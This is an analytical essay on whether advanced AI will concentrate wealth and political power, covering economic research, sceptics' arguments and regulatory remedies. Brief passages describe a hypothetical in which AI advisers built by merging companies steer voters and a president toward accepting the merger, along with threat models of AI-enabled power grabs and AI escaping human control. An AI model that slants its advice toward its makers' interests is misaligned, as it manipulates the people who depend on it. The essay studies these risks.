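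But oil wealth needn't corrupt a democracy. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. It put its oil income into a fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine discuss Norway at length and cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not. Much of the research concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it gives much less reason to think that a windfall would turn the United States or Germany into a dictatorship.

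The Norwegian example is limited because oil did not take Norwegians' jobs. They kept working and paying taxes, and around 70% of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil. No country has yet had a resource that replaced its workers. Norway shows that good institutions can manage a great deal of unearned money, but not whether they would last in a country where most people had no economic role.

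Poorer autocracies have also differed widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, from whom Drago and Laine take the comparison, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who feared a revolt provided hospitals and schools to win support.

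The Sultan of Oman had little need for productive citizens and still paid for their health care, which is a problem for the simple form of the intelligence curse. Drago and Laine answer that concessions made out of fear can be withdrawn, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove the fear. They may be right, but then the prediction depends on how AI affects a state's power to coerce as well as its revenue, and research on oil provides little evidence about coercion by machines.

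### Routes that need no coup

80,000 Hours combines these concerns with others into three routes by which AI could concentrate power. One is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to seize a government or another institution, in the extreme case with an army of machines. The structural-harm argument does not depend on a power grab. The other two routes, economic forces and "epistemic interference", could leave every institution formally in place.

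Both become easier because large projects would no longer need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting a project that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a handful of executives could go ahead without persuading them, and those with the best AI systems could do the most.

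The economic route includes both the loss of incentives that Drago and Laine describe and a more extreme possibility, in which one company or country outgrows everybody else. No company currently earns as much as 1% of world income. If one reached that level and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world's income stayed flat, it would overtake everyone else combined in the twelfth year. This is less alarming than it looks, because the company would have to fend off rivals, regulators and tax collectors throughout. 80,000 Hours itself calls the economic routes "quite speculative".

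Epistemic interference is anything that stops people from understanding what is happening and acting together against it. AI companies could keep their best systems secret, or events could move too fast for anyone without such a system to follow. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The government's economic models, which run on that company's technology, predict a collapse if he does. Voters consult their own AI advisers, most of them made by the two merging companies, and hear a persuasive case that the merger is good for the country, and the president quietly drops the idea.

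The scenario explains why people might fail to resist something against their interests, which the argument about incentives does not make clear. But there is little evidence for it so far, and 80,000 Hours describes epistemic interference as the least studied of the three routes. The experts it consulted disagreed about which route matters most. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay widely spread: AI may turn out less capable than expected, slower developers may catch up, and voters, journalists and existing elites will try hard to keep the power they have. Despite this uncertainty, it ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, largely because the harm would be so great and so few people are working to prevent it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) similarly treats the concentration of the world economy and the breakdown of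 democratic institutions as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### A warning from an AI company

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is less tentative. On 26 January 2026 he published an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

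In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei separates the concentration of economic power from job loss and from inequality itself. Democracy, he writes, ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population to run. If the economy no longer needed them, ordinary citizens would have no leverage, and a small group could effectively control government policy through its wealth. He thinks this may already be starting. AI data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. He sees the results in the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI.

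Amodei compares today's largest fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which equalled about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI companies, chipmakers and firms that build on their products earning about $3 trillion a year between them, with a combined value of about $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He worries that such a concentration of wealth would "break society". He also fears that AI will overtake less able workers first, and that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

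The comparison with Rockefeller gives Amodei's case only limited support. As Amodei says, fortunes reached the size of Rockefeller's before most of AI's economic effects, and Rockefeller's wealth did not stop the government from breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911. Amodei's case depends on his other claim, that the public still had leverage in 1911 because people were still needed. He gives only rough figures for his scenario of trillion-dollar fortunes.

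His position gives readers reasons both to discount and to believe what he writes. The claim that AI is about to take over the economy is good publicity for a company that sells AI, and by his own account Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in a year. But he also calls for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, and says ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for companies like his. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

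His remedies are hard to reconcile with the argument from bargaining power. He asks companies to stay out of political alliances and the rich to give more away, yet the argument says that people cannot rely on the goodwill of those who don't need them. He also warns billionaires that if they resist a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", but this warning has force only while the public can still impose a tax on them.

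### Owners still need customers

A common objection to this argument is that companies cannot get rich by impoverishing their customers, since people could not buy their products if nobody earned a wage. The objection has some force while machines do only part of the work, because widespread wage losses would hurt supermarkets and carmakers, whose owners might then lobby for government payments to households.

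Companies' need for customers does not directly protect wages. A company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, and its former staff are usually a tiny fraction of its customers. Each company could therefore gain by cutting jobs even if companies as a group lost sales. Companies also don't have to sell to households. In the data-centre boom that Krugman describes, they sell to each other. Drago and Laine expect an automated economy to have plenty of demand for land, energy and machines from firms, governments and the very rich. They think a chain of cafés would do badly in that economy and an energy company would do very well.

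With full automation, the objection fails for a simpler reason. Suppose the government taxes a company £100 and gives the money to a jobless person, who spends it on the company's goods. The company has its £100 back but has given away the goods. It might agree to this out of decency or because the law required it, but it has not made a profit. Owners want customers because customers have something to offer in return, and if machines could make everything the owners wanted, other people would have little to offer. This is an extreme case, and how close an economy could get to it depends on how easily machines can replace labour.

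### People still have the vote

The vote is a much better defence, because people can vote whether or not anyone wants to employ them. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies compete for their support because they turn out at elections. A population without jobs could in principle vote to tax AI profits and share them out, and the majority might be very large, since nearly everybody would gain.

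Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less influence. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would find the results hard to understand or criticise. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would also risk less by restricting their rights. 80,000 Hours adds that elections every few years may be too infrequent to matter if AI changes the economy in months, and that lobbying and misinformation could further distort elections. On this view, retired people do well partly because they live among workers, who expect to retire themselves and whom the government cannot safely anger.

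These replies show how the vote could lose its value, but not that it would. Kulveit and colleagues draw on a historical argument that states extended political rights because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Even if the rights began that way, they may outlast that need, because courts, parties and public habits have since developed around them. Evidence that established democracies cope well with oil wealth also suggests that the rights could last. But that evidence only concerns the effects of money, and AI could also supply a government's police and officials.

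Much therefore depends on when people use their votes. While employers still need most people to work, voters can back up an election result with strikes and lost tax revenue, and they could use that period to pass a law that gives them a share of AI income. If the researchers who said 2116 are right, voters have several generations to do this. Amodei suspected in January 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, although companies would take longer to adopt it. On that timetable, American voters might have only one or two presidential elections.

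## The case that the harms are overstated

Sceptics expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give voters much longer than a couple of elections to respond. They also doubt that AI's owners will keep most of the gains or that people will run out of paid work.

### Why better AI takes so long to matter

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but slowly.

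*AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that forecasters often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the wider process in which people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise around them. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes an AI code editor, which lets individuals build simple apps and may eventually lead to software tailored to each user.

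Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped to compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as reoffend or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are hard to check. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could flag cases that a doctor had already diagnosed.

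Elsewhere the delay comes from organisations. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in American productivity figures. Owners gained little from electrifying their factories until they redesigned the buildings around production lines, which also meant new ways of hiring and training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, partly because much of the knowledge in a firm is not written down, so developers may have to adapt their products sector by sector or even firm by firm.

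If critics are right that AI will take decades to reorganise the economy, the structural-harm argument's premise that correction comes too late is questionable. A five-year lawsuit is slow compared with a product launch, but it could end well before a 40-year reorganisation does.

They also expect people to stay in control of AI, because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business. A growing share of human work would consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers now watch over automated lines. This does not directly answer the structural-harm argument, which takes operators' control as given and is about who the operators are. But it does matter for bargaining power, because staff who supervise machines can still strike, refuse an order or leak. How much leverage that gives the public depends on how many supervisors a firm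 needs.

### Normal technologies can do great harm

Narayanan and Kapoor take the harms seriously, and rank inequality and the concentration of power above scenarios in which AI escapes human control, which they consider speculative. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these social and political risks become "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, because the social and political risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They include heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy in their list. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, since it brought exploitation and harsh factory work and helped give rise to socialism.

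These critics accept that the harms are real but dispute how soon they will arrive and how permanent they will be. They think the harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival but are "still extremely serious". The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds that new technologies normally create monopolies that governments then have to deal with, as happened with the railways, Standard Oil and AT&T.

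The best reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that a powerful organisation can act before most others have adopted a technology. Uber could change its London drivers' pay in early 2023 without first reorganising a workplace, because it controlled the app. Studies of diffusion measure how long most organisations take to use a technology well, but power can shift when a few use it early. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, accept a version of this point about crime, since attackers can do harm without slow organisational adoption. An employer that buys a finished surveillance tool might not have to wait long either, although the list of 50 applications suggests that many institutions keep using old methods for years. Krugman's data-centre mechanism requires only the investment, so it could hold down wages before most firms had learned to use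 AI.

Slow harms can also go uncorrected. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss social media, where regulators have been slow to act partly because a social ill is much harder to trace to a company's algorithm than a crash is to a car. If AI's effects on pay and political influence are similarly hard to trace, governments could have decades to respond and still not do so. Kulveit and colleagues' theory is about a gradual loss of influence. Slow diffusion is therefore a good answer to people who fear a sudden and permanent change, but a weaker one to people who fear a gradual change that nobody stops.

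### What the sceptics make of the 2026 models

Other critics dispute the timetable. They expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, treats this as the main disagreement. Derek Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that recursive self-improvement has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

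In a September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main limits on AI's effects lie outside the systems, in laws, habits and organisations, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement were achieved.

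They have largely kept to this position since. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. In June they published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, and in August *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor count both among their most important essays.

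The hardest test of this view so far came in September, when Anthropic published a chart showing that the share of its research and development led by its Claude models had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Narayanan replied that AI already wrote nearly all the code for many software teams, yet engineers had not become obsolete, the pace of releases had risen only moderately, and it was unclear whether users were getting better software. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He made an exception for "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement in a closed loop), which he thinks could break the balance between people and machines. He considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

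METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was more impressed by Anthropic's progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there, but METR relied on company data that outsiders cannot check. The article also describes several economic arguments that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, mainly because each further gain in AI research seems to require more resources than the last.

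Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how fast AI changes everything else, not how fast it improves, so none of this settles the matter. They wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' views much. That is consistent with their claim, but it means the usual news about AI cannot prove them wrong. They do name a measure that could, the speed at which organisations adopt AI for tasks with serious consequences.

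### How much innovators keep

AI can make its owners overwhelmingly rich only if they keep a good part of the value it creates, and innovators have usually kept very little. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated their share in a 2004 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

If a company finds a cheaper way to make steel and keeps the method secret, prices barely fall and its profits rise. Prices fall and customers gain if rivals copy it. Nordhaus called the innovator's share of the gain *Schumpeterian profit*, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, and defined it as profit above the normal return on investment and risk. Its size depends on how much of the gain the innovator captures in the first year and how fast that share shrinks as patents expire, imitators arrive and better products appear.

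According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001 kept 7% of the gains from an innovation in its first year, and that this share fell by 20% a year. After ten years, an innovator would keep less than 1% of each year's gain, and users would still get nearly all of it. Over the life of an innovation, the innovator's share came to about 2.2%.

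A simplified formula shows how these numbers fit together. If an innovation produces the same gain every year, the innovator's share of the total is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*),

where *a* is the first-year share, *d* is the rate at which it declines, and *r* is the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less. With *a* at 7% and *d* at 20%, a discount rate of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's 2.2%.

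Nordhaus used the estimate to explain the dot-com bubble. Between 1995 and 2000, the stock-market value of computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by close to $6 trillion. That rise could make sense if productivity in the sector had jumped and the firms could capture 90% of the gains. On his own figures, the same jump justified only about $400 billion. A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the gains from their innovations.

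There are reasons to expect that AI developers will also keep little of the value they create. Nordhaus thought information industries might keep even less of it than others, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, which would leave a developer little time to charge a premium for being ahead.

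But 2.2% is an average over half a century. A drug company with a strong patent can keep much more of the value it creates, while the value of better weather forecasting goes almost entirely to the public. The data also end in 2001, before the largest online platforms had fully developed. AI companies might be more like drug companies, especially if their customers find it hard to switch.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kurz's claim that monopoly profits have made up about 25% of American corporate income since 1981. Nordhaus put Schumpeterian profits at 0.19% of the value of capital a year, roughly a thirtieth of the after-tax profit rate of about 5.9% for non-financial corporations. Part of the gap is due to definitions, since Nordhaus counts only profit from innovation, while Kurz also includes monopoly profit earned in other ways, such as buying rivals. Kurz's narrow definition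 of capital may also inflate his figure. Even so, Nordhaus's estimate may be too low for AI.

Even if the percentage carries over, 2.2% could be a lot of money. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, it would be $220 billion, possibly divided among a handful of companies. The other 97.8% would not necessarily go to ordinary households, because users include firms that rent an AI model to replace their accounts department. Competition may force those firms to pass on the savings in lower prices, but the accountants benefit from that only if they still have an income. Nordhaus's result is good evidence against the simplest fear, that AI developers will keep nearly all the gain, but it is little evidence of how the rest would be divided between other owners and workers.

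### People who want people

The most extreme forecast of inequality is an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in which nearly everything eventually belongs to whoever was richest when machines replaced labour, or to their heirs. In January 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that such a world would be either much better than they feared or very unlikely to exist.

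If AI can do every job, he reasoned, it can also provide everyone with food, clothing and any service they can think of, so he saw no obvious reason for people to mind who owns the robots. He also found it odd to imagine AI that powerful remaining under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they kept control, he expected ideas about property to change a great deal as goods became abundant.

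His main argument is that people will keep wanting things from other people. He expects listeners to prefer a human podcaster, mistakes included, and most people to prefer a human lover, which would preserve an economy of courtship and status. He thinks AI art will make human art more valuable because buyers care who made it. As early evidence, he notes that OpenAI's video app Sora had slipped to 59th in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten social apps built around people. He also argues that Trammell and Patel are inconsistent, because if they assume that people will still envy each other amid plenty, they should also assume that people will still desire each other's company and work.

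Thompson acknowledges that he has a stake in this, since he makes his living from podcasts and a newsletter, and that his optimism may be wishful. In a footnote, he says he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art while he works hard to build up capital for her.

That footnote points to the weakness in the argument, which is that a taste for human work creates jobs only if the people who have it also have money. If most income went to owners, human artists, companions and entertainers would mostly be working for owners. Even if there were plenty of such jobs, society could still be sharply tiered. The examples Thompson knows best also employ few people, because one podcaster can serve a million listeners. Nurses and teachers are better examples for him, since each can look after only so many people at once, but many of them are paid from taxes.

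His point about property is stronger. Anyone who predicts who will own the world in a hundred years has to assume that courts will enforce today's titles throughout, and few property systems have lasted that long without large changes. This weakens the claim that the harms are irreversible, but the rules could change in either direction. Voters could claim a share of the robots, or the owners could use their influence to strengthen their claims. Thompson's preferred alternative, in which nobody controls the AI, would do little to reassure the rest of the population.

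He also treats inequality mainly as envy among people who have everything they need but know that somebody else has more. That leaves out the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live comfortably but have less and less say.

### Earlier forecasts of the end of work

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would need less and less human labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. They asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. American unemployment fell from a little above 5% that year to about 3.5% in 1969. A tax cut and the Vietnam War helped, but the number of Americans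 in work has more than doubled since 1964.

Sceptics also cite the longer history of farming. Ben Thompson notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, and 1% did 200 years later. Machines took over the work, food became far cheaper, and people moved into factories and then offices, often into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will continue because the value of a task tends to fall once a machine can do it, and people turn to whatever machines still can't do. The pattern seemed to hold up to May 2026. Derek Thompson found that employment and pay were rising even for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

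AI might still break the pattern for two good reasons. The first is its range. The machines of 1964, like the spinning mule, left other work for people to move into. They could calculate a payroll but could not talk to a customer, and much of the job growth since then has been in work that involves talking, reading and writing. AI that could learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people do would compete for new jobs as soon as they appeared. No earlier machine could do this, so the failure of earlier forecasts is only weak evidence about such AI. It is much better evidence about AI that still needs supervision, as Chollet says today's systems do.

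The other is speed. Americans left farming over two centuries, and often a farmer kept farming while his children took factory jobs. If AI did to office work in 20 years what machines did to farming in 200, people would have to change occupation mid-career, and many would probably end up in worse-paid ones. The sceptics' argument from past adjustment is therefore reassuring only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion. Even a full recovery in employment would leave some of the structural harms in place, since the Uber drivers whose hourly income fell had jobs throughout.

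## The case that these are regulatory problems, and that some remedies backfire

When Uber changed its drivers' pay, the drivers could at least turn to data protection law and the courts. Some critics conclude that such harms are "mainly regulatory". These critics may mean that the harms are not catastrophic, that existing law can deal with them, or that AI requires no special effort. Few people hold all three views, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

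### Three readings of "mainly regulatory"

Narayanan and Kapoor think the harms are serious but not catastrophic. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they still ask governments to do a lot, including strengthening safety nets and perhaps taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They also suggest that regulators could oversee compulsory negotiations between AI companies and publishers, who cannot bargain collectively.

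The American law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that existing law is enough, because contract law, tort law (civil liability for harm) and due process apply to new technologies as well as old ones, and judges can extend them case by case. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) agrees that many existing laws, such as copyright, apply to AI products, but also calls for new, targeted ones.

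Dickinson also comes closest to saying that AI needs no special effort. He calls his article "a defense of doing less" and wants legal change to be rare, modest and general. In his account, new technologies from the printing press to video games provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that lawmakers cannot know how a technology will develop, so they write rules before anyone knows which questions the rules should address. Agencies then struggle to update the rules, because changing them has become slow and legally risky.

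Dickinson's AI examples are defamation, liability for AI systems, manipulative design and deepfakes. In such cases a victim can usually identify who did wrong, but there may be no wrongdoer to sue when the labour share falls. His argument therefore works better for unaccountable decisions than for monopoly, and hardly addresses inequality.

Someone could also think the law is adequate and still want much more effort put into enforcing it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scheme for scoring AI policies, bases a fifth of its competition policy score on enforcement capacity. Competition law mostly works after the fact, so it depends on investigators, money and prosecutors' willingness to bring cases.

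*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI cases in American federal court opinions, found that courts dealt with harms from AI under older statutes rather than AI-specific law, as Dickinson would expect. But the cases were typically between companies, over intellectual property and consumer protection. Judges often dismissed claims because the claimant lacked standing (a concrete injury of their own) or had agreed to private arbitration, and several recognised kinds of AI harm rarely reached court. The study shows that a law can apply to AI without helping the people AI harms, though it cannot show that these victims got nothing, because federal opinions leave out state courts and early settlements.

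### Merger control and interoperability

Competition authorities use merger control to stop market power before it forms. Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify an authority and wait while it compares the likely market after the deal with the market without it. The authority can allow the merger, try to stop it, or allow it on the condition that the companies sell part of the business. A merger between two AI developers would leave customers with one fewer alternative. If a developer bought a start-up, the authority would also ask whether the aim was to eliminate a future rival.

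Vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of supply, raises a different problem. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that runs an AI model other firms depend on and also sells products that compete with theirs. The company can harm those firms without changing its prices, by giving them worse technical or contractual terms. For example, a legal-research start-up's answers might arrive more slowly than those of the model owner's legal product. The paper works out when this would be profitable, but it doesn't show that any company has done it.

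Interoperability and portability rules can address a firm that becomes dominant by winning customers, which merger control cannot. Interoperability rules make a firm let other companies' products work with its own, and portability rules let customers take their data elsewhere, so both make it easier to leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a right to move data means little without compatible formats and affordable transfer. A choice of apps also does little to protect customers if all the apps run on the same model or cloud service. The paper suggests that governments use their purchasing power, for instance by requiring exportable records and a workable way out of each contract.

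These rules might do more than breaking up a dominant firm. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a developer learns from its users, and the improved product attracts more users. Its lead also decays as its private knowledge loses value. The market tends towards monopoly if

*η* / *μ* > about 1.5,

where *η* is the rate of learning from users and *μ* the rate of decay. Breaking up the leader changes neither number, so one of the pieces would eventually dominate again. Making the leader share its user feedback would lower its private advantage. The result depends on learning from users being as important as the model assumes, and sharing feedback could also expose what people had told a chatbot in confidence.

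### Taxing capital or consumption

According to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI reduces the demand for workers, that revenue would shrink as a share of the economy just when more people needed support. The two economists would make up the difference mainly by taxing consumption. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

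Korinek and Lockwood would tax what people buy from AI companies but not the machines that produce it. A *token tax*, for example, could charge people a small fee for each thousand words a chatbot writes. Businesses would be exempt. Otherwise a law firm would pay the tax on its AI research and pass it on to a client, who would pass it on again, so the same work would be taxed several times. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots and computing power for now because it would discourage investment, and they compare it to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Robot taxes would also be hard to apply because nobody has a clear definition of a robot. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars doubt such taxes can be administered or justified.

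Consumption taxes tend to fall hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government could tax each person's income minus savings, with higher rates for bigger spenders. Someone who earned $10 million and saved $9 million would then pay tax on $1 million. That may be good for investment, but it does not fully address the worry that wealth turns into political power, because the $9 million gives its owner influence without being spent on anything taxable.

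Two of their other proposals would fill part of this gap. One is to tax economic rents, for example through a company tax that exempts the normal return on a data centre but still taxes monopoly profits. The other is public investment in AI companies through a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned investment fund.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* also expects consumption taxes to become inadequate if AI systems eventually run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything. It compares taxing such systems to harvesting, because the more a government takes today, the less is left to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income now over income later.

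Three other economists, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, would tax capital. Their paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, most income will go to whichever necessary input is slowest to expand. That would be chips and robots, which have to be built, rather than software, which is easy to copy. Governments would therefore have to tax the returns on chips and robots to pay everyone an income, or give everyone a share in owning them. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (March 2026), models when the tax should start. In the model, it is best to begin taxing AI when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. Much of the disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is therefore about timing.

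Remedies for monopoly and inequality can also conflict. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that more competition may shrink the profits a government hoped to redistribute. If competition cut a monopolist's profit from $100 billion to $20 billion, a 50% tax would raise $10 billion instead of $50 billion. Customers might receive the lost profit through lower prices, but people with no income would probably have gained more from the tax.

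### Notice and appeal

Rights to notice and appeal follow from the definition of accountability. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to stop someone's payments. If the office tells her about the decision and the grounds for it, she can correct a mistake in her file and appeal to somebody with the power to restore the money. The appeal does little for her if the reviewer only checks that the computer followed its instructions.

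Appeals work best for mistakes about individuals. An Uber driver might win a challenge to one fare and still have no say in the formula behind all the others. People also can't appeal against a harm they haven't noticed. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes this as one of the main arguments for regulating AI in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor are less supportive of this approach because the risks are hard to identify before anyone uses a system.

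They also see a danger in too much procedure. A law that treats decisions as either automated or human gives organisations little credit for finding new and effective ways to supervise AI. They cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who thinks American agencies have a "procedure fetish" and that their slow, incompetent performance undermines the legitimacy the procedures are supposed to provide. A welfare claimant, for example, needs a decision before her rent is due as well as a fair hearing.

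### Why concentration is not yet catastrophe

If these tools work even moderately well, concentrated power need not end in catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply failure analysis, an idea from engineering, and ask what would have to go wrong at each step from concentration to catastrophe. They write that concentration does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why the available means of correction would fail.

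Gradual disempowerment involves several steps. People hand important decisions to AI, lose real influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Handing over decisions does not prove that people have lost influence, and even a long loss of influence does not prove that it is permanent. Anyone making the same argument about monopoly would have to explain why merger control, taxes, courts and voters would all fail, and keep failing. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain this by arguing that the same changes would weaken several of these checks at once, but they do not show how strong the effect would be.

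This demand is fair, and it shows how much the structural-harm argument depends on the premise that correction comes too late. But it doesn't show that correction will succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear power became safer as institutions learned, but add that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Their standard also has a drawback as a guide to policy, because the best evidence that people cannot recover their influence would come after they had lost it. And governments can act against an ordinary monopoly without expecting a catastrophe.

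### Restricting AI or spreading it

Some remedies could make the concentration of power worse. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit how many people or organisations have powerful AI. These include licences to build or distribute powerful models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models. They doubt these restrictions can work for long. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs are falling, and malicious users can ignore a licensing law. Governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep enforcing the restrictions.

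The restrictions would also reduce competition. A large developer can spread the cost of obtaining a licence over many customers, while a small one may give up. If most applications then ran on a few approved models, a flaw in one model would affect every application built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the approved companies' staff would have the access needed for some safety research.

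Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They want better technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and support for a free press. They also favour open models and several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that these last two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

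Resilience mainly means absorbing shocks, so it is a better answer to a cyberattack than to a slow change in who owns the economy. A country could recover from every incident and still become more unequal each year. Open models would help by giving customers an alternative, but a small firm with a free model would still have to pay somebody for computing power.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees a trade-off between controlling advanced AI and distributing it. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he writes that fear of misuse leads people to restrict the best models to governments and trusted companies, while fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely. He rejects both extremes, but wants restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks.

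In a scenario Barak imagines, terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage, and the American government panics and bars the public from all new models. The best AI is then available only to its developers and the security services. He also argues that a pause in AI development could protect the companies already in the lead, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that had already tested weapons. He doesn't rule out a pause, and notes that the treaty was judged worthwhile despite this drawback. His employer, OpenAI, sells access to AI and so has an interest in wide distribution, but by his argument a pause could protect OpenAI too.

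Promoting competition in AI can make it less safe. 80,000 Hours points out that a single developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the self-driving car, competition led engineers to turn off the emergency brake. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also warns that leading developers may avoid joint safety work for fear of an antitrust investigation.

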